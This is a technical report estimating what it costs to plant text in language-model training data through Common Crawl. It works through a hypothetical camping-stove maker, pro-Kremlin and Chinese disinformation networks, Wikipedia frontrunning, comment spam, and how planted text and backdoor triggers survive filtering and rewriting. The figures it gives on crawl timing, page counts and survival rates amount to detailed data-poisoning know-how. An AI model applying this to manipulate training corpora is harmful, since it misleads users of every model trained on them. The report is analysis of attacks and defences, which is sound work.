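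| Material | In Common Crawl | In Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| Glassbridge article pages | Archived without their text | No trace found |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Archived with their text | Some reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | No trace found |
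| One RT article | At least 17 captures during 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish with the help of AI tools. DFRLab credits part of the increase to the English site's sitemap, which makes its pages easy for a crawler to find. The sitemap alone probably wasn't enough, because Common Crawl staff explained in the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022) that they sampled sitemaps only for domains they considered important. DFRLab also suspects that the crawler had raised its rating of the domain.

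The limits from 2022 support that suspicion. A domain at the bottom of the ranking could supply at most 1,000 pages per crawl, or about 13,000 over the year. The English Pravda site supplied about three times as many, so if the limits hadn't changed, it must have risen well above the bottom (this reference's inference). Some of the links that raised it may have come from critics, since a link in an exposé counts toward centrality the same as any other.

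Even so, the network was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl fetched them. Forty thousand pages is far more than the estimated 525 needed to shift a base model's answer, but these articles cover many subjects, and nobody knows how many will pass filtering.

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that pass off state media content as independent news. Its article pages load their text through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the crawler saved pages with no article in them. The same sites carry paid press releases as ordinary text, which the crawler saved intact. Llama could complete a March 2023 release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. It could also supply phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to the network. But press releases appear on many sites at once, so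 the model may have learned them from other sites.

RRN, which DFRLab calls Reliable Russian News, belonged to a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. DFRLab takes RRN's absence from Llama's answers as a sign that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a site is used in training. Meta does its own deduplication and filtering, so it may well have removed the pages. But models rarely memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data, so Llama could have trained on some RRN pages, and even picked up their claims, without being able to reproduce the text.

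The article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab attributes Llama's near-perfect recall of the article to repeated captures by crawlers, but copies on other websites could also explain it. Llama's ability to recite the article also doesn't show that it would assert the article's claims when a user asks about them.

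DFRLab acknowledges most of these limits. It warns that the method can't precisely reconstruct a model's training data, and that Llama 3.1 is about two generations behind the current frontier. It used Llama 3.1 because few large base models are public. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the audit couldn't test whether any model had learned from them.

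The audit's prediction that the Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore too strong. It relies partly on the 250-document experiment, which didn't test claims of this kind. The audit does establish that a bulk publisher can get tens of thousands of pages into Common Crawl within a year, and that a web design choice can keep a whole network's articles out.

### The AI companies' own crawlers

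Common Crawl matters because many developers have used it. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation report found that 64% of 47 language models had trained on some filtered version of its data. OpenAI and Anthropic also collect training pages with GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so a page that Common Crawl misses can still reach a model. Burns (2026) therefore goes too far in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* by telling site owners that "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model."

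Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything like Common Crawl's ranking rules, page limits or monthly counts. Their documentation mainly covers what each crawler is for and how to block it. The hosting company Vercel reported in December 2024 that both companies' crawlers downloaded some JavaScript files but didn't run them, while Google's crawler rendered pages in full. If that is still true, Glassbridge's articles would be missing from their crawls too, but Google could read them.

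The stove maker can't check its progress with these companies either. Anyone can search Common Crawl's index for a page, but only OpenAI can see what GPTBot collects. A site's server logs show that GPTBot fetched a page, but not what OpenAI did with it.

### Who blocks crawlers, and who doesn't

Many publishers now block these crawlers. About 492,000 sites mention Common Crawl's crawler in their robots.txt files, and roughly 95% of those block it, according to *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a 2026 article by the marketing agency Relevant Audience. Those sites are little more than 1% of the domains in a typical crawl, but they include some of the best-known ones. The agency also cites a count in which 75% of top American and British publishers blocked AI training crawlers.

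Other blocks don't appear in robots.txt. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on every new domain since 1 July 2025. Some owners may not know that their sites are closed to crawlers. A stove maker that put its new sites behind Cloudflare without checking the settings could pay for thousands of pages that no training crawler can read.

Cloudflare announced a pay-per-crawl scheme at the same time, at first as a limited trial. It lets a site charge crawlers per page instead of blocking them. Large AI companies could afford to pay for the pages they want. Common Crawl would have much more trouble paying, since even a tenth of a cent per page would cost $2.2 million for a crawl the size of November's. If charging becomes common, models trained on open data will lose more good text than models from the richest companies.

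In June 2026, the trade group Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, according to *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026). The group wants Common Crawl to stop collecting publishers' pages and to remove protected material from its existing datasets.

It is hard to tell how much blocking has already changed the crawl. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 45.2 million hosts, about 9% fewer than a year earlier. Blocking may be one reason, but a change in the crawler's settings could have had the same effect.

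People who plant text let crawlers fetch it for free, so when other sites block crawlers, planted text makes up a larger share of what remains. Blocking can also reduce the number of planted pages needed to change a model's answer. In the earlier example, 400 pages recommended a rival stove, and changing the base model's usual answer took an estimated 525 to 3,600 planted pages. If half of the 400 pages were on sites that blocked crawlers, the upper estimate would fall to 1,800. The reduction would be smaller if the developer still used old snapshots or had licensed the publishers' articles directly.

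Blocking also lowers the fee worth paying for a sponsored article. The earlier comparison assumed that half of sponsored articles reach the training set and that 1% of the maker's own pages do, which made $10.50 the highest fee worth paying. If three quarters of the magazines on offer block training crawlers, at most a quarter of the articles can reach the training set through those crawlers, and the highest fee worth paying drops to $5.25. A buyer can check a magazine's robots.txt before paying, but that file won't show a block set in Cloudflare.

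## When pages are captured and how long the wait is

If the manufacturer puts its Tarnwick pages online on 1 August 2026, Common Crawl could first capture them in its August crawl, which ran from the 7th to the 20th. Paris and colleagues released that snapshot on the 24th. If the manufacturer published on 21 August instead, the first chance would be the September crawl.

There are long gaps between crawls. Common Crawl's June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June, and the next ran from 7 to 25 July, according to its blog. A page that appeared and vanished in the 18 days between them had no chance of entering a monthly snapshot.

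The real deadline also comes before the crawl opens, because the crawler finds many new addresses through links in the preceding month's crawl. If a hiking magazine links to a Tarnwick page on 5 August and the crawler fetches the magazine on the 12th, the page's address can join September's crawl list at the earliest. A sitemap can speed this up, but mostly for sites Common Crawl already knows about.

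OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such calendar for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so the manufacturer can't plan around those crawlers at all.

### From snapshot to chatbot

Once the text is ready, training still takes weeks. The Olmo 3 team spent 56 days on its largest model. A developer that began on 24 August and kept to that pace would finish on 19 October, 79 days after the Tarnwick pages went up. This estimate doesn't include time for filtering the text beforehand or testing the model afterwards.

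Actual waits are longer. Llama 3.1 could complete CGTN's March 2023 press release about its Iraq War documentary. Meta released the model in July 2024, so the text took about 16 months to reach users. The model's training data ended seven months before its release, so a page published in January 2024 was too late to be included.

With the same seven-month lag, a developer that stopped collecting text at the end of August 2026 would release its model around the end of March 2027. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single 2024 model, Llama 3.1. Developers differ in how long they test a model, and some update an existing model with newer text instead of training a new one from scratch.

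### Sampling from a changing pool

A page that misses one crawl may get into a later one. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, by three Common Crawl engineers, models this as repeated draws from an urn. The urn holds every address the crawler could fetch, and each round has two steps:

1. The crawler draws a share c of the addresses at random.
2. A share α of the addresses survives to the next round. New addresses replace the rest.

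If a page has probability α of surviving each round, a page the crawler has just captured has probability α^Δt of still existing Δt rounds later. If it still exists, the crawler has probability c of drawing it again in that round. The share of one crawl that reappears in the crawl Δt rounds later should therefore be c × α^Δt.

Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, had already fitted this simple version to 15 crawls of German university websites. They estimated that each crawl captured 46% of the pages it could have reached, and that 73% of pages survived from one year to the next. They inferred the total number of pages from the overlap between crawls, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

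The simple version fails on closer inspection. The engineers also counted how many distinct addresses accumulate over a long run of crawls, which should give the same c and α as the overlap does. It didn't, for the German sites or for Common Crawl. The overlap depends mostly on pages that keep coming back, and the running count mostly on pages that are new each time. So the engineers split the urn into a stable core, which always survives and which the crawler always fetches, and a changing remainder. If κ is the core's share, the formula for reappearance becomes

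g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^Δt

where c and α now describe only the remainder. For the German pages, the fitted values are κ = 0.06, c = 0.51 and α = 0.62. That α appears to be a yearly figure, since it then roughly reproduces the earlier fit. After one year the formula gives 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.51 × 0.62, or about 36% of pages reappearing. After three years it gives 17%, and it never falls below the core's 6%.

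For Common Crawl, the engineers fitted the model to domains instead of pages. Both measurements put κ at about 0.4, and c is about 0.78. Presumably c applies only to the remaining domains, as in the German case. If so, about 40% of the domains within Common Crawl's reach appear in every crawl, and each of the others has about a 78% chance of appearing in any given crawl.

The reappearance formula is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the model. It describes pages that are already in a crawl, but it uses the core's share of the urn. The core's share of each crawl is larger, about 46% with these values, because the crawler fetches the whole core but only part of the remainder. The formula should use that larger share, though the difference is too small to matter to the stove maker.

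The two measurements still give different values for c after the split, so the engineers think the remainder isn't uniform. Some of its domains appear nearly as reliably as those in the core, while others rarely appear. A new domain with few inbound links probably belongs to the second group, so 78% is likely too optimistic for the Tarnwick sites.

### How long a page must stay online

The manufacturer decides how long its pages survive, so α doesn't matter while it keeps paying for the domain names. If each crawl misses a page with probability 1 − c, then n crawls in a row all miss it with probability (1 − c)^n. For a 90% chance of at least one capture, that has to fall to 0.1 or below:

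n ≥ log(0.1) / log(1 − c)

With c = 0.78, the chance of capture reaches 95% after two crawls, so two months online would be enough. But this is the time it takes to capture at least one page from a domain, not a particular page. A domain with 16 pages would appear in about 77% of crawls even if each page had only a 9% chance of being fetched.

There is no equivalent fit for single pages in Common Crawl. A rough substitute is the share of all known addresses that one crawl fetches. By Nagel's figures, that share was 12% in 2023 and would be about 9% for the November 2026 crawl if the database hasn't grown. The table shows what each rate implies, as calculated for this report.

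| Source of the rate | Chance per crawl | Crawls for at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, domains outside the core | 78% | 2 |
| German university pages outside the core | 51% | 4 |
| One consultant's website, July 2026 | 43% | 5 |
| All addresses known to Common Crawl, 2023 | 12% | 19 |
| The same, at the size of the November 2026 crawl | 9% | 25 |

At one crawl a month, a page might wait from five months to a little over two years to be captured. The German crawls ran only twice a year, so four of them took two years. The low rates may understate a new page's chances, because they average over all known addresses, including those already fetched that there is little reason to fetch again, while a large part of every crawl goes to addresses never fetched before.

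In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel (2022) told a mailing-list user that Common Crawl deletes addresses it hasn't observed for 13 months. If nobody links to a Tarnwick page and no sitemap that the crawler reads lists it, the page may be eligible for only about 13 crawls before its address is deleted. At a 9% chance per crawl, the page has a 70% chance of being captured in that time. Keeping it online longer doesn't raise that chance until the crawler finds the address again.

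Crawls aren't independent of each other, although all these numbers are calculated as if they were. If a low ranking kept a domain's pages out in August, it will probably keep them out in September too, so that domain's true wait could be far longer than the one in the table.

### Pooled snapshots

Waiting helps only if developers train on more than one snapshot. *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, a search consultant's guide, contrasts C4, a well-known training corpus built from a single 2019 crawl, with newer corpora that combine many crawls. RedPajama v2 uses 84 snapshots, and FineWeb uses more than 96 and is still growing.

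A corpus like C4 uses a single monthly snapshot, so a page must be online that month, and even then it has only a 9% chance of being captured. A pooled corpus combines snapshots from many months, so a page that stayed up for two years has about an 89% chance of being in at least one of them. Once captured, the page remains in that snapshot even if it is later taken down. Common Crawl also tries to vary its monthly samples, so several together cover much more than any one does.

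Pooling snapshots could also include a page many times if it stays up. A page in the core would appear in all 24 snapshots over two years, while a page with a 9% chance of being in each one would appear in about two. All 24 copies of the core page survive if the developer removes duplicates only within each snapshot, but only one survives if the developer compares the snapshots with each other. The difference is large for a buyer of planted text, because the estimated 525 pages could be 525 separate pages or a few dozen that the crawler captured repeatedly.

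Checking for identical files would miss most of the repeats. Common Crawl reports that, in data up to late 2024, only about 1% of content matches exactly between two monthly crawls, which is about the size of the measurement error. Yet about two thirds of the pages in a recent crawl are at addresses that Common Crawl had fetched before. Most of those pages must have changed at least slightly since then, perhaps only in a date or a list of related articles. To find the repeats, a developer has to compare the extracted text and accept near matches.

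The crawler also limits the number of copies. According to *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2026), the software estimates how often each page changes and visits unchanging pages less and less often. It might capture a static page giving the weight of a stove, then not capture it again for many months. Keeping such a page online mostly raises the chance that it is captured at all.

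### Editing just before the copy

A page has to stay online for months because nobody outside Common Crawl knows when, or whether, the crawler will fetch it. Wikipedia used to be much more predictable. It forbids crawlers on its live site and offers regular snapshots instead, and many training sets include one. For instance, English Wikipedia made up 1.5% of The Pile.

Carlini and colleagues showed that this allows an attack they call frontrunning, in which someone makes a false edit to an article shortly before the snapshot software copies it. Volunteers may remove the edit within the hour, but it remains in the snapshot and in every training set built from that snapshot. Unlike their split-view attack, which required lasting control of a web address, frontrunning only requires the edit to stay up briefly on someone else's page.

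In 2022, English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace over nearly a day, so researchers could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. They also found, from 18 months of editing history, that about 32% of reversals of bad edits came more than an hour after the edit.

Combining the two, they estimated that false edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is cautious in that it counts an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the article could have been copied and lasted until the latest, and it assumes only one attempt per article. But it ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its power to block addresses, and the team doubted that anyone could get near 6.5% in practice. They made no edits themselves and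 based the figure entirely on past records.

Of 35 other Wikipedias, 22 were easier targets than the English one, and estimates across the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be captured. Models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over a full day. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a false edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. The second is to delay each snapshot's release and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They found that volunteers reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot as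 a five-minute delay. Neither defence helps much with a subtle falsehood on an article that few people watch.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. The 6.5% figure applies to the 2022 snapshot schedule and would no longer hold if Wikimedia copied pages in a different order or moderators worked faster.

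Frontrunning would be of little use for the Tarnwick 3, because a new camping stove is unlikely to have a Wikipedia article to edit, and one article would supply only one of the estimated 525 documents needed. The method is better suited to attacks that need only a few documents, or to subjects on which Wikipedia is one of very few sources.

The same trick would be harder to time against Common Crawl. Its crawl windows are roughly predictable, but according to Nagel, the crawler splits its list of addresses into 100 parts, shuffles each part and works through them all over about 14 days. Someone who altered a page on another person's site would have to keep the change in place for up to two weeks, and the crawler might not fetch the page at all.

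### What the wait costs

In the cost equation, keeping a page online longer raises both its price and its inclusion rate p. The 1% used so far for p isn't tied to a duration, but a page that stays up for one month can't have the same inclusion rate as one that stays up for three years.

The table applies the 9% capture rate to the stove maker's 52,500 pages on 990 domains, at $11.17 per domain per year. The figures are this report's own calculations and cover only capture by Common Crawl, before any filtering.

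| Years online | Pages captured at least once | Total registration cost | Cost of each page added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,100 | $11,100 | $0.31 |
| 2 | 46,700 | $22,100 | $0.95 |
| 3 | 50,600 | $33,200 | $2.87 |

Renewing the domains for a second year costs three times as much per captured page as the first year did, because the crawler has already captured most of the pages it was going to find. The manufacturer would do better to spend the money on new domains with new pages, unless the developer trains only on recent snapshots. In that case, old captures are useless and the pages have to be online when the new snapshots are made.

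Pooling snapshots helps the manufacturer because, if developers keep reusing old ones, a page it paid for once can enter the training data of several generations of models, long after the page's domain has lapsed.

The wait is often a bigger obstacle than the expense. If the manufacturer expects to sell the Tarnwick 3 for three years and the wait is 16 months, as it was for the Iraq War press release, chatbots will be unable to answer questions about the stove from their training for almost half of its time on sale. A spring discount or a launch date would be out of date before any model learned it. Common Crawl has long acknowledged, on the page for its news crawl, that its monthly schedule is "not well-adapted" to current events. It releases the news crawl, a separate collection, continuously. This shortens the wait for a copy of the text, but a developer still has to train and release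 a model.

Planting text therefore makes more sense for claims that will still matter in two or three years, such as a brand's reputation, a government's account of a war or a drug's safety record. Planted text can also hurt whoever paid for it if it lasts too long. If the manufacturer replaces the Tarnwick 3 with a Tarnwick 4, it can correct its own website in an afternoon, but models trained on the old snapshots may keep recommending the discontinued stove.

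## How much planted text survives extraction and filtering

Developers discard most of each Common Crawl snapshot before training on it, so a captured Tarnwick page may still never reach a model. The 1% used so far for the inclusion rate p was only an illustration. Published survival rates for captured pages range from 0.2% to 15.3%, partly because people count different things.

### What each stage removes

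Ettinger and colleagues counted what was left after each stage of building Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

| Stage | Documents left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.67 billion | 99% |
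| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 33% |

Extraction mostly affects which words on a page survive, but it also affects how well the trained model performs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that models trained on text from dedicated extraction software scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of benchmarks than models trained on Common Crawl's plain-text version.

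Besides short and repetitive pages, the rules remove pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and pages that are very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, or contain stock spam phrases. A small classifier predicts each page's language, and only English pages are kept. An ordinary page of English prose about a camping stove would pass most of these filters.

Duplicate removal is a bigger problem for anyone publishing in bulk. When Dolma 3's software finds several near copies of a page, it keeps the one crawled most recently. This helps someone who buys an old hiking site and adds a paragraph to its articles, because the altered version replaces the original. The next step cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) from pages, leaving at least one copy. If all 52,500 Tarnwick pages carried the same product description, nearly every copy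 could disappear while the rest of each page stayed.

In the last step, the team sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then decided how often to repeat each tier. In one example, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times.

Overall, 1.2% of the documents reached the final mix. Other corpora have similar or somewhat higher rates. Li and colleagues cut 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%, for their DCLM corpus. For a current model, the company Reflection first removed exact copies, which cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The general English pages that remained held 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near copies cut this to 47.0 trillion, rules to 14.9 trillion and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion, so 6.6% of those tokens survived. Scientific and technical pages outside maths and code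 kept about a third of their tokens because Reflection wrote separate rules for them after finding that the standard rules removed too much technical text.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from 2026 crawls through their own reproductions of three pipelines. The FineWeb reproduction kept 8.7% of the pages, the C4 one 15.3% and the DCLM one 0.2%. The DCLM figure amounts to about four pages and is an eighth of the rate that DCLM's creators report, so it probably reflects the reproduction more than DCLM itself. The gap between FineWeb and C4 is large for pipelines that *FLUX* (2026) describes as "largely homogeneous" in their core design, so thresholds evidently matter a lot.

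For the stove maker, 1.2% is too low an estimate. Its pages are in English, as were only 28.1% of pages in that 2026 sample. Its pages are also new, whereas Dolma 3's 252.6 billion documents include many repeat captures of the same pages. If 28.1% of those documents were English, about 55% of English pages passed the rules. A third of the distinct pages were then included in the final mix, so by this report's own calculation, an original English page has roughly an 18% chance of inclusion. English may have been more common in the older snapshots, and at a 45% share the chance would be 11%.

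Multiplying that 11% by the 67% chance of capture in the first year gives a p of about 7%, so the manufacturer would have to publish about 7,500 pages instead of 52,500. But this assumes that its pages survive as often as the average English page, and near copies would survive much less often.

### Comments on other people's pages

The stove maker could save the cost of websites by posting comments on pages that already exist. Graf and colleagues reached their 0.13% inclusion rate for such comments in three steps, using a method they call HalfLife:

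1. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%.
2. They simulated adding comments to such pages and ran the extraction software. It kept the comment 71.9% of the time.
3. They put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. Three successive steps passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%, which multiply to 5.5%.

The estimate is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

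At that rate, getting 250 comments into the training set takes roughly 190,000 pages drawn at random.

But a person or program looking for somewhere to comment doesn't have to draw pages at random, and would skip those without a comment section because doing so takes very little effort. Counted only over pages that have comments, survival is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, which is thirty times the rate over randomly drawn pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents through takes about 6,300 pages. The 4% figure is more useful for the cost equation, because the buyer pays c only for comments it posts, and the search for suitable pages belongs in the fixed cost F.

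That 4% leaves out several obstacles. For example, many sites only let registered users comment. Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems in 100 of the files that make up a snapshot, and 84,429 of those pages (23%) had forms open to people without an account. It is unclear whether the 3.4% already allows for this. By Ostendorff's figures, 100 files are about 0.1% of a snapshot, or a little over 2 million pages. About one in six pages would then have a comment system, and just under 4% would have an open form. The second figure is much closer to 3.4%, so the 3.4% may already count only open forms. If it does include pages that require an account, the overall rate for anonymous comments falls to 0.03%, and getting 250 documents through takes about 820,000 random pages.

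Moderation is a bigger unknown. The team posted only on its private test sites, whose default settings allowed anonymous comments. Real sites often have spam filters or an owner who approves each comment. If only one comment in ten got through (an invented figure), the 4% would fall to 0.4%. The crawler also has to revisit the page after the comment appears, which could take months.

HalfLife also counts each comment as one document, however short it is. If the number of tokens matters more, matching the 250 long documents of the gibberish experiment would take about 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each. At a 4% survival rate, someone would have to post around 210,000 comments by this reference's own arithmetic, which makes comments look like a poor substitute for publishing one's own pages.

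Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and the spread between FineWeb and C4 suggests that another pipeline could change the result considerably. They also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, to see whether better-written comments survive more often. Survival did not rise significantly, which makes sense because the filters accept or reject whole pages, and a comment is a small part of somebody else's page.

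### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Text in advertisements survives much less often than text in comments, and even a crawler that ran the scripts to load the advertisements would get nothing useful. Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with a browser that ran every script and waited for the advertisements to appear. About 76% of the slots held a separate embedded page, whose text does not become part of the page around it. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was a mixture of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by advertisers. For automated advertising, p is therefore effectively zero, and spending more does not raise it.

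Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how well planted text survives this rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. For each kind of planted text, they used 257 to 310 pages that had already passed the filters.

| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
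| Trigger phrase for a jailbreak | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of a question | 1.0% |

Rewriting pages before training is a strong defence against backdoors but a weak one against marketing. The rewriting model drops the gibberish used in a backdoor or replaces it with something readable, but it preserves the meaning of a claim about a brand. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, someone would have to publish about 80 times as many gibberish documents, but only 1.5 times as many brand claims.

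Rewriting may do more against marketing than the 65.3% figure suggests. The brand claims were originally questions and answers, and only 34.3% of the rewritten pages kept both the claim and that format. Losing the format matters because plain-text claims had essentially no effect on the team's two largest models after fine-tuning.

### Why a well-written falsehood gets through

A quality classifier learns from two sets of examples, one good and one ordinary, and scores a new page by which set it resembles. For Dolma 3, the good examples included sample answers for training chatbots, real conversations with ChatGPT, and explanations people had posted on Reddit, while the ordinary examples were general web text. Neither set was chosen by whether the text was true, so the classifier can't learn to tell true text from false.

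Developers usually pick a classifier by training models on the pages it keeps and comparing their benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data, which gives developers little reason to hire people to read it. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), C4 and DCLM were built without assessing factual accuracy. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, and Nemotron-CC, another large web corpus, it was assessed in part at most.

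To isolate the effect of style, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with three classifiers. All three gave the new versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

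Despite this weakness, most pages stayed on the same side of the cut-off, so style alone doesn't decide whether a page passes. The weakness comes partly from the training examples. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from scores assigned by a large language model, and human annotators who rescored 100 pages rated them 0.77 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers had chosen pages with large gaps between the two versions, so the average error across all pages is probably smaller.

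The best evidence on deliberately wrong text comes from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed false text and faulty code to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses. They checked a sample by hand and found that about 70% of the prose documents contained at least one error, such as a baseball team that doesn't exist. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0% of the prose and C4's kept 50.8%. Both rates were higher than for unfiltered web pages.

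Most unfiltered pages fail because they aren't in English, so comparing the false text with all pages doesn't show that the filters favor false text. If all the non-English pages failed, FineWeb's pipeline kept about 31% of the English ones and C4's about 54%. The false text therefore did worse than ordinary English pages under FineWeb and about the same under C4. Most of the rejected false text broke one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain's prose resembles technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

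The results for code are clearer because language doesn't affect them. A standard code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code had defects before filtering, and so did about two thirds of the code that survived.

A comment's content can have little effect on whether its page passes filtering. One of Graf and colleagues' test comments stated that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page carrying it passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the minimum.

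Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for planted text in a corpus that developers use. In 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages from a site running Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless generated pages. The team searched two FineWeb releases covering 36 of those captures and found one page. The reproduced pipeline had kept 3.0% of similar pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that planted text can get from a website into a released corpus.

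Filters still remove a great deal of planted text for reasons unrelated to its truth, which may be why the nearly 10,000 archived RRN pages left no trace in Llama. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality classifiers work mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the good examples they were trained on. One classifier in that study favoured shorter texts because its good examples were short. Such biases vary between classifiers. *Gaperon* (2025) found that DCLM's classifier favoured text resembling exam questions, while the study's own classifier, trained on broader ratings that included accuracy, did not clearly favour it.

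Commercial filters may also be stricter than the public ones in these tests. On a small set of pages that Reflection had labelled good or bad by hand, the FineWeb-Edu classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 52% of the time, against 50% for chance. DCLM's classifier did so 65% of the time and Reflection's own 91%. The set was deliberately difficult, and it tested quality, not truth. But a buyer who tests pages on a public classifier learns little about how a private one would score them.

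### What the proposed defences would cost a buyer

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software either remove comments or filter them more strictly than other text. Removal would bring p for comments close to zero but would not affect the stove maker's own websites. It would also discard a lot of useful discussion, including the kind of Reddit answers that Dolma 3's classifier learned to favour.

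Before a crawler arrives, websites could raise c, the cost of each comment, by requiring an account or limiting how fast people can post, and they could lower p by moderating comments. WordPress, the most common blogging software, runs about 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' larger sample, so a change to its default settings could reach most of them.

They also propose comparing snapshots and flagging pages where new comments have appeared since the last crawl. The same check could catch a paragraph about the Tarnwick 3 added to an old hiking article, which would lower p for anyone who buys an established site. Suspicious additions are hard to separate from the small routine changes that most pages undergo between crawls. The check also can't be used on a new website's pages, because they have no earlier version to compare.

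Provenance filters, which use information about where a page comes from, would affect the stove maker's own sites most. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. A developer could extend the idea to websites with no track record, which would lower p for new domains and push buyers towards established sites. This would raise F, or c if they pay for sponsored articles. It would also reduce the weight given to honest new websites, such as a small manufacturer's site describing a real stove.

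Dolma 3 already uses blocklists, the crudest form of provenance filter. Blocking a domain cuts p to zero for every page on it. A replacement domain costs only about $11 a year, but its owner has to wait for the crawler again, so the delay is probably a bigger setback than the fee.

Knowing what to block is harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend watching the online communities where people announce tools like Poison Fountain, and such posts led them to three sites whose output crawlers had captured. However, 88.5% of the generated pages they found in Common Crawl came from two other websites, run by the developer of a similar tool, and no post in their data mentioned either one. Someone planting text to sell stoves would have even less reason to announce it.

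The same team also recommends checking facts. Having GPT-6 Luna read all 8.14 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's cleaned web pool would cost about $810,000 at list price, which a large developer could afford. One web search for each of the pool's 9.67 billion documents would cost about $97 million, before paying for the model to read the results (both figures are this reference's own arithmetic). A developer could save money by checking only pages that make surprising claims.

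Fact-checking would lower p most for claims that contradict what other pages say, such as a false boiling point or an invented vaccine side effect. Those claims already need the most planted text. Fact-checking would have little effect on claims about the weight of a new stove, for which the manufacturer is the only source.

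## The total for a new product, a known brand and a settled fact

Every term in the cost equation now has at least a rough value, so we can estimate the cost of three goals. The stove maker wants models to learn about the Tarnwick 3. A famous brand wants models to favor it over an equally famous rival. Somebody else wants models to state a medical falsehood instead of a settled fact.

The stove maker needs about 1,000 documents in the training set. That is nearly double the earlier minimum of 525 and about the number of joint mentions at which OLMo-7B encoded a relation well. The famous brand needs about 870 articles of 600 tokens, or 520,000 tokens, the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model. For the medical fact, the target is 200,000 documents, which roughly matches the number of existing mentions of an average medical topic in The Pile, based on figures from Alber's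 team reported by TechSpot.

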